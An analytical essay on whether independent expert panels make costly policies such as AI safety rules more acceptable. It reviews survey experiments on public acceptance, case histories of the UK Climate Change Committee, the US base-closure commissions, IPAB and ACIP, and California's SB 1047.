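People seem happier for experts to draft and carry out policies than for experts to replace elected politicians altogether. In a 2017 conjoint experiment, 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania each chose between two ways of making policy on one of five issues. The options varied in who would design the policy, decide on it and carry it out.

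People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if independent experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. They were also 9 points more likely to choose it if experts, rather than a cross-party parliamentary committee, carried out the policy. Whether experts or parliament made the decision had no significant effect, although a referendum was about 5 points more popular than a vote in parliament. The preference for experts came from people with low or medium trust in politics.

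Climate change was the exception, where experts had an 18-point advantage in both designing and carrying out policy. People even preferred experts to parliament, by 7.5 points, for making the decision itself. The researchers had expected people to favour experts more on technically difficult subjects, but the results for security, which they also classed as difficult, didn't differ clearly from those for immigration or taxation. Frontier AI could resemble either climate or security, so the climate figures are an unreliable basis for predicting support for an AI panel.

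Voters may want more control when they have more to lose. In a survey experiment before the March 2011 election in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, acceptance of a decision didn't generally depend on who made it, but people preferred more direct control when their core interests were at stake. By that logic, most people would leave a security standard for AI models to specialists but would want a say in a rule they thought might put them out of work or delay a medical treatment.

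### Scientific standing and its limits

Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025), in *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, tested whether information about an agency's science makes people accept the agency. In June 2022, they gave each of 1,476 Dutch adults one of six accounts of how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, had assessed the weedkiller glyphosate. Half of the accounts described the agency as relying on scientific experts, high-quality data and rigorous methods. The accounts also described its performance, legal compliance and moral conduct as good, described them as bad, or left them out.

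People then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the assessment was reasonable, whether they would accept the recommendation and whether they trusted the agency. These are the averages of the three ratings:

| | Bad reputation | No information on reputation | Good reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No detail on the science** | 2.74 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| **Detail on the science** | 3.72 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

Detail about the science helped in every column, most of all when the agency had a bad reputation. But an agency with good science and a bad reputation (3.72) still scored lower than one that people knew nothing about (4.03). A good reputation made no significant difference compared with no information. A panel could therefore lose more from one scandal than it had gained from years of good conduct.

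These results are more favorable to experts than those of Heinzel and Liese, who found that naming a health institution did not raise average support for COVID-19 measures. One likely reason is that the Dutch participants learned how the agency worked, not just its name. Another is that they had less at stake. Most of them barely knew the agency, and only 37% opposed the use of glyphosate, so the experiment mostly did not test whether people accept a decision they dislike.

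An agency's scientific standing helped less once politicians objected to its advice. *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (Mazepus and Rimkutė, 2026) reports an experiment on how 1,519 people in Finland and Slovakia judged the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) when their national parliament wanted it to change its advice on storing aged meat. EFSA's average legitimacy score was 4.64 out of 7 without an objection from parliament, and 4.20 when parliament objected and the agency kept its advice. Changing the advice instead made no significant difference to the score.

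Explaining the science didn't significantly raise the score either. Endorsements from the World Health Organization and from food regulators in Japan, New Zealand and Canada raised it slightly, from 4.13 to 4.34, but this effect was no longer significant once Mazepus and Rimkutė controlled for differences between the two countries. A message expressing care for consumers and their families also produced a small increase. But everyone answered the same questions before and after reading that message, so some people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

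Some participants may have sided with their own parliament because EFSA is an EU body, so a national panel might lose less support when a parliament disagrees with it. Still, an American panel on AI safety could expect objections from the president, who has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax. Explaining the panel's methods again might not overcome those objections.

### When people dislike the result

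A panel matters most to the people who lose by its advice, but the evidence about them is weaker. In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 leaders of food, packaging, retail and hospitality companies a newspaper article about a fictitious EU requirement for organic packaging on all food. The rule would be expensive for companies and could raise prices. Five versions of the article differed only in whom the agency had consulted.

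The table gives the average acceptance of the procedure, from 0 to 1:

| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who wished to reply | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens thought no better of a committee made up only of business groups than of no consultation. They preferred the mixed committee even to a consultation open to everybody. Company leaders also rated the mixed committee highest, but only 4.4% of those invited took part, and the mixed committee's lead over the open consultation was too small to be reliable.

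None of this made citizens or company leaders more willing to accept the packaging rule. Acceptance was about the same in all five groups. Beyers and Arras did find that citizens who thought well of the procedure were more willing to accept the decision, and that this link was about twice as strong on the far right as on the far left. Right-leaning people generally liked the rule less, so a good procedure may have softened their opposition. But people may also have thought better of the procedure because they already liked the rule.

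That possibility is central to the main challenge to this idea. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) argue that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance by improving their procedures, because people care far more about whether they like the outcome. They base this on 28 experiments in Sweden. In many of them, people imagined that expert officials, local politicians or voters in a referendum had made a decision, such as banning religious symbols in schools. In others, researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 per class to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Pupils said which they preferred, the class decided by a randomly assigned procedure, and the pupils then said how willing they were to accept the decision.

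Getting the preferred outcome consistently affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did, even when the procedure was a direct vote, probably the most effective one a government can offer. Whether experts or elected politicians made the decision rarely mattered. In another survey, 1,001 Swedish adults answered questions about a local ban on begging, a topical dispute at the time. The outcome had a large effect on acceptance, but holding a referendum instead of a council vote had no significant effect.

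Esaiasson and colleagues grant that people who see a procedure as fair are more willing to accept its result. But a better procedure must first make people see it as fairer, and that must then make them more accepting, and each step weakens the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better procedure raises people's sense of fairness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each full point of fairness adds 0.5 to acceptance. Acceptance then rises by only 0.1. Outcomes also affect how fair a procedure seems. In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got what they wanted judged the same procedure to be fairer than people who didn't.

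Most of the participants were Swedish teenagers, and few of the procedures would have seemed scandalous to a Swede. We can learn little from the experiments about how people react when they think a company has bought the experts. Esaiasson and colleagues also accept that fair procedures may build trust in government over many years, even if they don't make people more willing to go along with a single decision.

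*Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*, by Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues, reports a June 2020 survey in which 9,022 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden rated different procedures for approving pesticides. Support for a procedure rose by 22 percentage points if it included monitoring a pesticide after approval, with the power to withdraw it, and by 15 points if it used only independent studies instead of only the manufacturer's. A 3% rise in food prices lowered support by just under 8 points, and the most popular procedure would still have had 65% support with that price rise.

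People then saw a procedure they had rated among the highest and said whether they would accept a decision on glyphosate that went against their own view. Those who supported the procedure had about twice the odds of giving a more accepting answer. For example, if 30% would otherwise have accepted the decision, doubling the odds would raise that to about 46%. This would be a large effect, but Zeitlin and colleagues did not randomise who supported the procedure. Trusting people may both rate procedures highly and accept decisions they dislike, even if neither causes the other.

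The two sets of findings may also conflict less than they seem to. Monitoring and the power to withdraw a product are partly procedure and partly outcome, so someone who thinks glyphosate is dangerous has a practical reason to mind it less if the authorities will keep checking it. The Swedish experiments, by contrast, mostly changed who decided and kept the decision the same.

If so, a panel can probably increase public acceptance more by improving a mandate than by endorsing it. It might find a cheaper way to audit a model, exempt low-risk medical tools, or require the legislature to review the rule by a set date. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that people support climate policies largely because they think the policies work and won't hurt them, and better advice could make an AI mandate both more effective and less harmful to the public. A panel's independence would matter mainly to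 the legislators deciding whether to believe it, but none of these experiments tested legislators.

### Who decides what a risk is worth?

Critics of expert rule object that panels take value choices out of politics and present them as technical findings. Beyers and Arras reject the idea that agencies are apolitical, because many agency decisions create winners and losers. A panel might estimate that a six-week security review would cut the yearly chance of a serious AI accident from 2% to 1% and would delay some useful medical software. Experts can improve both estimates, but their expertise can't determine how much delay a patient should accept to make everyone else a little safer.

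The Bayes example has the same difficulty, because it assumes that whether a measure is worth its cost is a fact that a good panel could discover. Two legislators who agree on every probability may still disagree about which measures are good, and so about how often the panel makes mistakes. A libertarian and a safety campaigner could each conclude from the same record that the panel leaned the wrong way.

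The usual reply is that experts can advise while elected members decide. Voters can then still remove the people who made the decision, and the preference for experts in designing and carrying out policy fits this division of work. This works only if the elected members really do decide. If a panel offers a single recommendation, based on reasoning that no legislator can follow, they have little choice but to approve it. A panel would do better to publish its estimates separately from its judgement of what they are worth, and to set out a cheaper and a stricter option beside the one it prefers.

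An advisory panel can't stop a government from giving in to pressure before an election. Letting legislators shift blame to experts also makes it harder for voters to know whom to punish, so a law passed that way may be easier to enact but have a weaker moral claim to obedience. One compromise would be for legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much may be spent to reduce it, while experts decide which tests show that a model meets the standard.

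### What the panel would need

How members are appointed matters first, because people look for signs of who controls a panel. Leaders of both main parties and scientific academies could each nominate members, and every member could publish their financial ties to AI companies. The Danish experiment suggests that this would reassure the public only a little. Legislators may care more, because they need to know whether the panel is balanced or made up of enthusiasts.

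Secure tenure protects the value of the advice. If members of the balanced panel feared dismissal and therefore endorsed half of all bad measures instead of a fifth, an endorsement would raise the legislator's belief from 40% to only 52%, rather than to 73%. Fixed terms that outlast the next election, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make that fear less likely.

The panel should also include people who disagree, both to bring out information and because the Belgian participants preferred a mixed committee. An AI panel might include a security engineer from a developer, a critic of the industry, and someone who doubts that catastrophic risk deserves much attention. Companies and campaign groups have a strong interest in the result, so it may be safer to let most of them give evidence without a vote. However, the Belgian experiment tested a consultation committee, and people may be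 less pleased with experts who only listen to both sides.

If the panel publishes its reasons, outsiders can check its work. The Dutch results suggest that a plain account of the experts, data and methods can raise a little-known body's legitimacy, at least before politicians attack it. The panel should also publish the measures it rejected, because legislators can't judge an endorsement without knowing how readily the panel endorses measures. Some evidence about frontier models would have to stay confidential to protect security or trade secrets. In those cases the panel could publish its conclusion and describe the kind of evidence behind it, and show the evidence itself to a few legislators in private.

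Finally, the law could require the government to respond publicly to the panel's advice within a fixed time, say 60 days, and to give reasons for any advice it rejects. In research on how politicians respond to the public, Esaiasson found that listening and explaining won more acceptance than following majority opinion, provided people believed that politicians had paid attention, but people who didn't get the decision they wanted rarely believed this. A duty to respond would therefore probably help legislators and journalists, who could hold a minister to a written answer, more than it would console opponents of an AI mandate.

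## What have independent panels achieved in other policy areas?

The Climate Change Committee, an independent British panel, can only advise, but the government has had to reply to it in writing every year since 2009, so there is a long record of what a duty to respond achieves. Three American bodies had stronger powers on paper. The Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) commissions decided which military bases should close. Congress designed the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) to restrain spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends who should get which vaccines, and most private insurers must then pay for them.

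| | Climate Change Committee (UK, 2008) | BRAC commissions (US, 1988–2005) | IPAB (US, 2010) | ACIP (US, 1964) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal powers** | Recommends limits on emissions and reports on progress | Reviewed and changed the Pentagon's list of bases to close | Would have proposed Medicare savings when spending outgrew a target | Recommends vaccines, which most private insurers must then cover |
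| **Who appoints** | Ministers | From 1990, the president with the Senate's consent, after consulting leaders in Congress | The president with the Senate's consent, after consulting leaders in Congress | The health secretary |
| **What the legislature must do** | Vote on each five-year limit | Reject the whole list within 45 days, or the closures go ahead | Find equal savings elsewhere, or the cuts go ahead | Nothing |
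| **Costs** | None directly; the committee put the cost of net zero at 1% to 2% of GDP | Lost jobs and trade around each base | None, because it never acted | Vaccine bills for insurers, and so higher premiums |
| **How it fared** | Still at work, but the Conservatives would repeal the law behind it | Closed 97 major bases in its first four rounds; last used in 2005 | Never had a member; repealed in 2018 | Lost all 17 members in June 2025; has not met since December 2025 |

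### Climate targets and climate measures

Parliament created the Climate Change Committee through the Climate Change Act 2008, which the House of Commons passed by 463 votes to 3. The Act originally required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero, which means the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. The law also limits total emissions in each five-year period. The committee recommends each limit, called a carbon budget, and Parliament votes on it about 12 years before it takes effect.

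*The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) describes the UK's Committee on Climate Change, which has eight members, about 30 staff and an average budget of £3.7 million a year. The prime minister appoints the chair and other ministers appoint the members, most of them technical experts, for terms that don't follow the electoral calendar. But ministers have rejected some candidates and been slow to approve others, and the departments whose work the committee judges also fund it. If the government ignores its advice, the committee can only embarrass the government or hope that campaigners will sue over a missed legal target.

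Parliament has mostly followed the committee's advice on targets. Of the committee's five main recommendations between 2008 and 2016, Parliament adopted three in full and two in part. The hardest to pass was the fourth carbon budget in 2011, which the Treasury opposed. Parliament passed the recommended limit but insisted on a review, and the limit survived the review. But the government quietly dropped the committee's advice to tighten two earlier budgets, and later wanted to use the slack in those budgets to offset shortfalls in future ones.

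The committee's advice on how to meet the targets has fared much worse. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, read the government's replies to 592 recommendations from the committee's progress reports of 2009 to 2020. They classed each reply as an acceptance, a rejection or non-committal. The breakdown comes from a briefing on the research, CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025):

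| Subject | Recommendations answered | Accepted | Non-committal | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 484 | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| Preparing for a hotter climate | 108 | 27% | 24% | 49% |

The government accepted only 2% in full. Dudley and colleagues describe this figure in two different ways, so it could mean about 12 recommendations or about three.

The most likely reason for the gap is timing. Nobody had to pay immediately when MPs voted in 2016 for a 57% cut in emissions by 2030, whereas a rule about heating homes costs someone money almost at once. The government's responses fit this explanation. It was less likely to accept recommendations that contained a numerical target or a deadline, or that concerned buildings. It was over four times more likely to accept proposals for cutting emissions across several sectors than proposals aimed at one, perhaps because nobody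 in particular had to act on the broader ones.

Repeating advice seemed to help. Recommendations about preparing for a hotter climate were nearly five times more likely to be accepted if the committee had made them before, and CAST advises other panels to be tenacious. But the committee chose what to repeat, and it may have favored ideas that were gaining support anyway. *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (Dudley, 2023) combined the same data with 36 interviews and concluded that outside conditions, including the government's priorities and the support of interested groups, mattered more than how the committee framed its advice. Ministers were also more likely to act during or after extreme weather. Repetition may help mainly by keeping a proposal ready until a flood or a new minister makes the government more willing to act.

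An acceptance rate of 23% doesn't prove failure, since a panel could raise its rate by recommending only what ministers already planned to do. Written acceptance also isn't a good measure of what governments later do, because they can accept a proposal and then neglect it, or reject one and adopt it years later under another name.

### Who quotes the committee

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan also searched the official record of Parliament for every mention of the committee between December 2008 and May 2018. They found 856 mentions, 484 in the Commons and 372 in the Lords. In 2010 there were about 7 mentions of the committee for every 100 of "climate change", and by 2017 there were 13. All the main parties cited it, but Labour accounted for about 60% of the mentions in the Commons and the Conservatives for just under 25%. Conservatives cited it about half as often as one would expect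 from their number of seats. Lord Deben, the committee's chair and a member of the Lords, made 5.8% of all the mentions.

In the debates on carbon budgets, everyone who cited the committee while calling for action wanted the government to do more. A later version of the study, *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), describes the committee mainly as a "knowledge broker" that gave politicians information they trusted. It reports little evidence that governments used the committee to justify decisions they had already made.

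Mentions are weak evidence of influence. Labour was in opposition for most of those years, and an MP who already wants a tougher policy will quote whichever authority supports it. One of the three researchers, Sam Fankhauser, had served on the committee, as they disclose. The count does establish that politicians who disagreed about policy were mostly willing to argue from the same figures.

### The case against the committee

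In *Hot Air*, published by the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, Hewson (2021) argues that the committee lets politicians impose huge costs without properly seeking voters' consent. Her best evidence concerns the net zero target. In 2019 the committee advised that reaching it would cost 1% to 2% of GDP, but it published the underlying calculations only long after the target became law. It resisted requests to release them, partly by arguing that they would confuse the public. A tribunal eventually ordered their release and found that nobody outside the committee had examined the costs in such detail. According to Hewson, the business department had a higher estimate, which the Treasury held back.

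This is a serious criticism of any panel that advises on costs. After little debate, MPs accepted a price they could not check. Hewson blames both the MPs and the committee for this.

She also raises conflicts of interest. Newspapers reported that clients of Lord Deben's family consultancy stood to gain from the committee's recommendations, though Parliament's standards commissioner cleared him of breaking its rules on declaring interests. Another member, Rebecca Heaton, worked for Drax, an energy company developing a technology that the committee said Britain would need. Heaton and the committee said she took no part in work directly involving Drax.

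The committee has also widened its interests. By 2021 it was advising on the foreign aid budget and on how much meat people should eat. Covering more subjects makes it harder for a panel to present its views as technical. In *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (Institute of Economic Affairs, 2021), the institute's Annabel Denham accuses the committee of "acting like an eco-activist NGO".

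Hewson's broader claim, that the committee has taken over decisions that belong to politicians, is less convincing, because ministers rejected or dodged about three quarters of its policy recommendations. The claim fits the targets better, since MPs tended to adopt them as the committee proposed.

### After the parties stopped agreeing

The Conservatives and Reform UK, a party to their right, have abandoned the old agreement on net zero. A Commons committee of mostly Labour MPs blames the agreement's breakdown on energy price shocks and the rise in the cost of living that followed, according to LBC's *Government urged to scrap phrase net zero as it has become ‘toxic’*.

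As the agreement broke down, politicians used the Climate Change Committee's work differently. Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, studied debates on net zero between March 2023 and March 2025. Speakers from every side still cited the committee, and most treated its analysis as authoritative. But government members mostly used it to defend investment in fossil fuels and the reversal of climate policies, while the opposition used it to demand more action. For instance, Conservative ministers defending new North Sea oil and gas licences cited the committee's projection that Britain would still use some oil and gas in 2050. The earlier study had found little sign of similar use. Some politicians also began to challenge the committee's authority.

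A related paper by Averchenkova and Machani (2026) draws on more than 1,700 contributions to debates from 2019 to 2025, about twice the earlier number of mentions in a shorter period. The two counts may not use the same unit, but politicians clearly still talk about the committee even though they now disagree about its purpose.

The Climate Change Act, which created the committee, is now under threat. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie planned to propose a repeal bill on September 2, 2026, using a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to make the case, but the party dropped the plan the night before. Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposes repeal, notes in *The Conservatives have traded conservation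 for a scorched earth policy* that Bowie had just joined the shadow cabinet, which may have disqualified him, and that the bill would also have abolished the committee.

On November 27, 2026, Badenoch hardened the pledge by announcing that nobody, including sitting MPs, could stand as a Conservative at the next election without signing a commitment to repeal. *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR* (Self, 2026) reports that she called it a way to show voters that the party could be trusted. The Conservative Party's *Candidates Covenant* covers the Act, the 2050 target and the carbon budgets. It is slightly looser on climate than on its other specific demand, leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. Candidates "will vote" to leave the convention but are only "expected to vote" for repeal.

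For now the Act remains in force. The Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, reaffirmed the 2050 target in September 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Why has ‘net zero’ become such a political headache for Britain?* The committee still reports that the government is moving too slowly. In November, MPs again criticised ministers for failing to act on its advice about preparing for a hotter climate, according to the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *ESNZ Committee sets deadlines for Government action*.

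The committee was meant partly to assure investors that climate policy would outlast any one government. Hewson doubted that it could, since Parliament can repeal the Act at any time, and Badenoch's pledge supports her doubt. Still, the Act has made a reversal harder to hide. A party that wants to abandon the target has to say so before an election, win a majority and pass a law, whereas without the Act it might have let the policy lapse.

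### How Congress closed its own bases

Members of the US Congress used to be very good at protecting military bases from closure. A 1977 law required the Pentagon to study the effects of any large closure and notify Congress first, and the Pentagon closed no major base over the next decade. Members were acting partly out of self-interest, but they also had a reasonable worry that a president could punish an opponent in Congress by closing the base in that member's district.

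In 1988 Congress handed the choice to a commission, and it laid down a lasting procedure in 1990:

1. The Pentagon published its criteria and then a list of bases to close or shrink.
2. The commission held public hearings and could change the list where the Pentagon had departed substantially from the criteria.
3. The president approved or rejected the whole list, and could send it back once for changes.
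4. Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list. If it did nothing, the closures went ahead.

Members of Congress could not remove individual bases from the list, and a hypothetical example shows why that mattered. Suppose that closing 30 bases in 30 districts would save $3 billion a year, or about $7 million for each of the 435 House districts, and that each closure would cost its district $60 million a year.

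If the House votes on one base at a time, a closure is worth only about $230,000 to each district, and hardly any member will fight for that. The member whose district would lose $60 million will offer almost anything to stop it. The 30 threatened members can also agree to save one another's bases, and soon no bases are left on the list. If the House must instead accept or reject the whole list, 405 districts stand to gain about $7 million each, and the rules don't let the 30 threatened members win votes by removing a single base.

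The default also helped, because no member had to vote to close a base. Members whose bases were on the list could attack the commission, vote to reject the list, and truthfully tell voters that they had tried, even though the vote failed. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list. Even if both chambers had rejected it, the president, who had just approved the list, could have vetoed their resolution. Members had also agreed to the procedure before they knew which bases it would close, when each could still hope that their own would be spared.

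Communities had a real chance of persuading the commission to keep their bases open. In 2005 it rejected the Pentagon's plans to close a submarine base in Connecticut, a naval shipyard in Maine and an Air Force base in South Dakota.

A list that Congress accepts can still cost more and save less than expected. Congress's auditors later found that the 2005 round had cost about $35 billion to carry out, instead of the expected $21 billion. The estimate of net savings over 20 years fell from about $36 billion to about $10 billion.

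The procedure also depended on Congress agreeing to use it again. In 1995 President Clinton approved a list that included two large Air Force repair depots, in California and Texas, but proposed to keep many of the jobs there by bringing in private contractors. Republicans accused him of politicizing the process before the 1996 election, and there was no further round until 2005. During the 2010s the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round, and Congress refused each time.

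### The Medicare board that never met

Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, with a default much like the base commissions'. If Medicare's chief actuary forecast that spending per patient would grow faster than a target, the 15-member board would propose savings. The health secretary would carry them out unless Congress passed a different plan that saved as much. If the board produced no plan, the secretary would write one.

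The law forbade the board to ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits, so most of the savings would have come from cutting payments to doctors, drug companies and private insurers. Opponents still called the board a "death panel", a phrase that Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, had popularised in 2009 while attacking a different part of the reform.

No Republican had voted for the final Affordable Care Act, so one of the two parties opposed the board from the start. Groups representing doctors and drug companies lobbied to abolish it, and many Democrats disliked giving up Congress's control of Medicare. Obama never nominated a member. Medicare spending grew slowly enough that the actuary never called for savings, so the board was no longer urgent and had no achievements that anyone could defend.

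In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 for repeal, with dozens of Democrats in favour. Congress completed the repeal in February 2018, although its budget office expected this to cost $17.5 billion over ten years.

An all-or-nothing plan worked for closing military bases but could not work for cutting Medicare. A list of base closures leaves most districts untouched, but every district has doctors and Medicare patients, so hardly any member of Congress could support cuts without political risk. A base commission also disbanded once it finished its work, while the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) would have proposed new cuts whenever Medicare spending grew too fast. The groups it threatened therefore had a reason to get it abolished before it started, and they had eight years to do so.

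### The vaccine committee without members

ACIP had the opposite history. For about 60 years, health secretaries of both parties appointed recognised experts to it, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency it advises, usually followed its recommendations. Congress relied on the committee so heavily that the Affordable Care Act required most private health plans to cover its recommended vaccines free of charge. But the health secretary still chose the members and could dismiss them.

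In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines whom President Trump had made health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory panel. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026), a newsletter from the anti-vaccine group he used to chair. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged his changes in court.

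On March 16, 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that he found some of them "distinctly unqualified" and ruled that Kennedy had ignored a law requiring balanced advisory committees. Murphy also set aside the new committee's votes, including one to weaken the recommendation on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns.

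His order didn't bring back the old members, so ACIP has been unable to work. It last met in December 2025. *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (thevaccinecourt, 2026) reports that officials cancelled its meetings in March, June and October 2026, and that the next is due on February 24, 2027. The government has appealed against the block on Kennedy's appointees. At a hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed the block. The court had not ruled by November 10. The CDC has invited nominations for new members, but government lawyers expect any new committee to face another lawsuit.

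In August 2026 regulators approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Because ACIP has not voted on it, private insurers don't have to cover it, and some people under 65 have paid for it themselves. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains that people on Medicare can get it free because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the Medicare law rather than leaving them to the committee. For older vaccines, the insurers' trade group has promised to keep following existing recommendations until the end of 2027, but its members are not required to do so.

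Kennedy's defenders point out that other administrations have also replaced scientific advisers. *ACIP Goes Back to Court* (Glasspool Malone and Malone, 2026) cites the Biden administration's removal in 2021 of the members of two panels that advised the Environmental Protection Agency. A court let the removals stand. Robert Malone has a stake in the argument because Kennedy appointed him to ACIP, but the precedent is real. It suggests that many American advisory panels have kept their independence mostly because officials chose to respect it.

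### What separated success from failure

Legal power explains little of what these panels achieved. The base commissions and IPAB both had a default that favoured their proposals, but the commissions closed dozens of bases while IPAB never met. The Climate Change Committee has lasted 18 years with no power over policy.

Agreement between the parties better explains how the panels fared. Members of both American parties accepted that the military had too many bases and disagreed mainly about which ones. Britain's main parties agreed on the aim of cutting emissions when they created the Climate Change Committee, and its position weakened once they no longer agreed. There was never such agreement behind the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB). The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) had support from both parties for decades, but it lost its members within months after someone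 who rejected its approach took over the health department.

How long the losers had to organise also mattered. A base commission finished its work within months, and its closures were expensive to undo. A continuing body needs protection for years, because its opponents need to win only once. AI safety rules would probably need the same lasting protection, since the companies subject to them would keep opposing them year after year. Most members of Congress have no frontier developer in their district, so they hardly need a bundled list to protect them from local anger.

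The two panels that came under attack after years of work had very different legal protection. Kennedy could replace ACIP's members without asking Congress, whereas the Conservatives need to win an election and pass a law to abolish the Climate Change Committee. ACIP's seats are also more worth capturing, because its votes decide what insurers must cover and so set part of national health policy, while the Climate Change Committee's members can't compel anyone to act. A legislature that gives a panel's advice automatic legal force should therefore protect its members much more strongly than it would protect ordinary advisers.

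### Did the panels make the difference?

Legislatures often create a panel because they already agree on the goal, and rules with broad agreement tend to last with or without one. A panel may therefore have little to do with a rule's survival. The invented figures below cover 100 costly rules, and the parties agree on half of them. A rule survives 80% of the time if the parties agree and 30% if they don't, and a panel has no effect.

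| | Rules with a panel | Of which survive | Rules without a panel | Of which survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties agree | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Parties disagree | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| **All rules** | **50** | **35 (70%)** | **50** | **20 (40%)** |

Overall, the survival rate is 30 percentage points higher for rules with a panel than for rules without one, but this difference comes entirely from where legislatures chose to set panels up.

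The bias can also make panels look less effective than they are, because politicians sometimes give them the hardest cases. Congress, for example, appointed a panel to handle military base closures because the problem was too painful for it to handle itself.

It is unclear how much Britain's climate committee contributed to the country's fall in emissions. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan note that emissions fell by more than 40% between 1990 and 2018, and that the fall began well before the Climate Change Act but sped up afterwards. Hewson replies that official reviews credited the committee without examining what would have happened in its absence. Britain was also burning much less coal by then, and wind power was getting cheaper. The committee may have contributed to those changes, since it pressed for reform of the electricity market, but we can't observe what would have happened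 without it. Parliament's early deference to the committee is also weak evidence of its influence, because, as Averchenkova and her co-authors say, MPs adopted the first targets under the same consensus that had produced the Act.

The evidence that a panel caused a policy change is strongest for the base-closure commissions. Congress and the Pentagon closed no major bases for a decade, and closures began after Congress changed the procedure. The end of the Cold War must have made later rounds easier, but it can't explain the first, because that commission reported in December 1988, almost a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Congress had also begun to want savings by 1988, or it would not have passed the law. Most plausibly, members already agreed in general that some bases should close, and the procedure let them act on that agreement. After 2005 they no longer wanted closures and declined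 to use the procedure, although it was still available.

Studying cases where agreement broke down partly avoids this problem, because a panel that only reflected agreement should lose its influence when the agreement ends. The Climate Change Committee has lost some influence. Politicians now dispute its authority and quote it selectively, but in the debates of 2023 to 2025 most of them still treated its analysis as reliable. This is modest evidence that the committee does more than reflect agreement, at least by improving the quality of the argument.

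More than 40 countries now have a climate advisory body, so researchers could compare countries where the parties were about equally divided but only some had such a body. Dudley and colleagues observe that most research so far has examined how these bodies were created and what their duties are, and little has examined whether they change policy.

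## Have expert panels made AI safety laws easier to pass?

California provides the closest thing to a test. Its legislature passed a frontier AI safety bill in 2024 without an expert panel's advice, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, after a panel had reported, the legislature passed another bill, and he signed it. The panel may have helped, but the second bill also required much less of developers.

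### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047, which failed, mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year.

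The bill would also have created its own panel, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Its members would have included specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, and none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. State officials would have needed the board's approval to change which models the law covered, but whoever appointed a member could have dismissed that member at will, much as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. later dismissed the federal vaccine advisers.

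Wiener had already made concessions. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that late amendments removed both a proposed regulator, called the Frontier Model Division, and a duty to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Another late amendment went against the companies by bringing the audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

Experts split over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and worked for Meta at the time, opposed it, as did Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) also lists leading California Democrats in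 Congress as opponents, including a former Speaker of the House.

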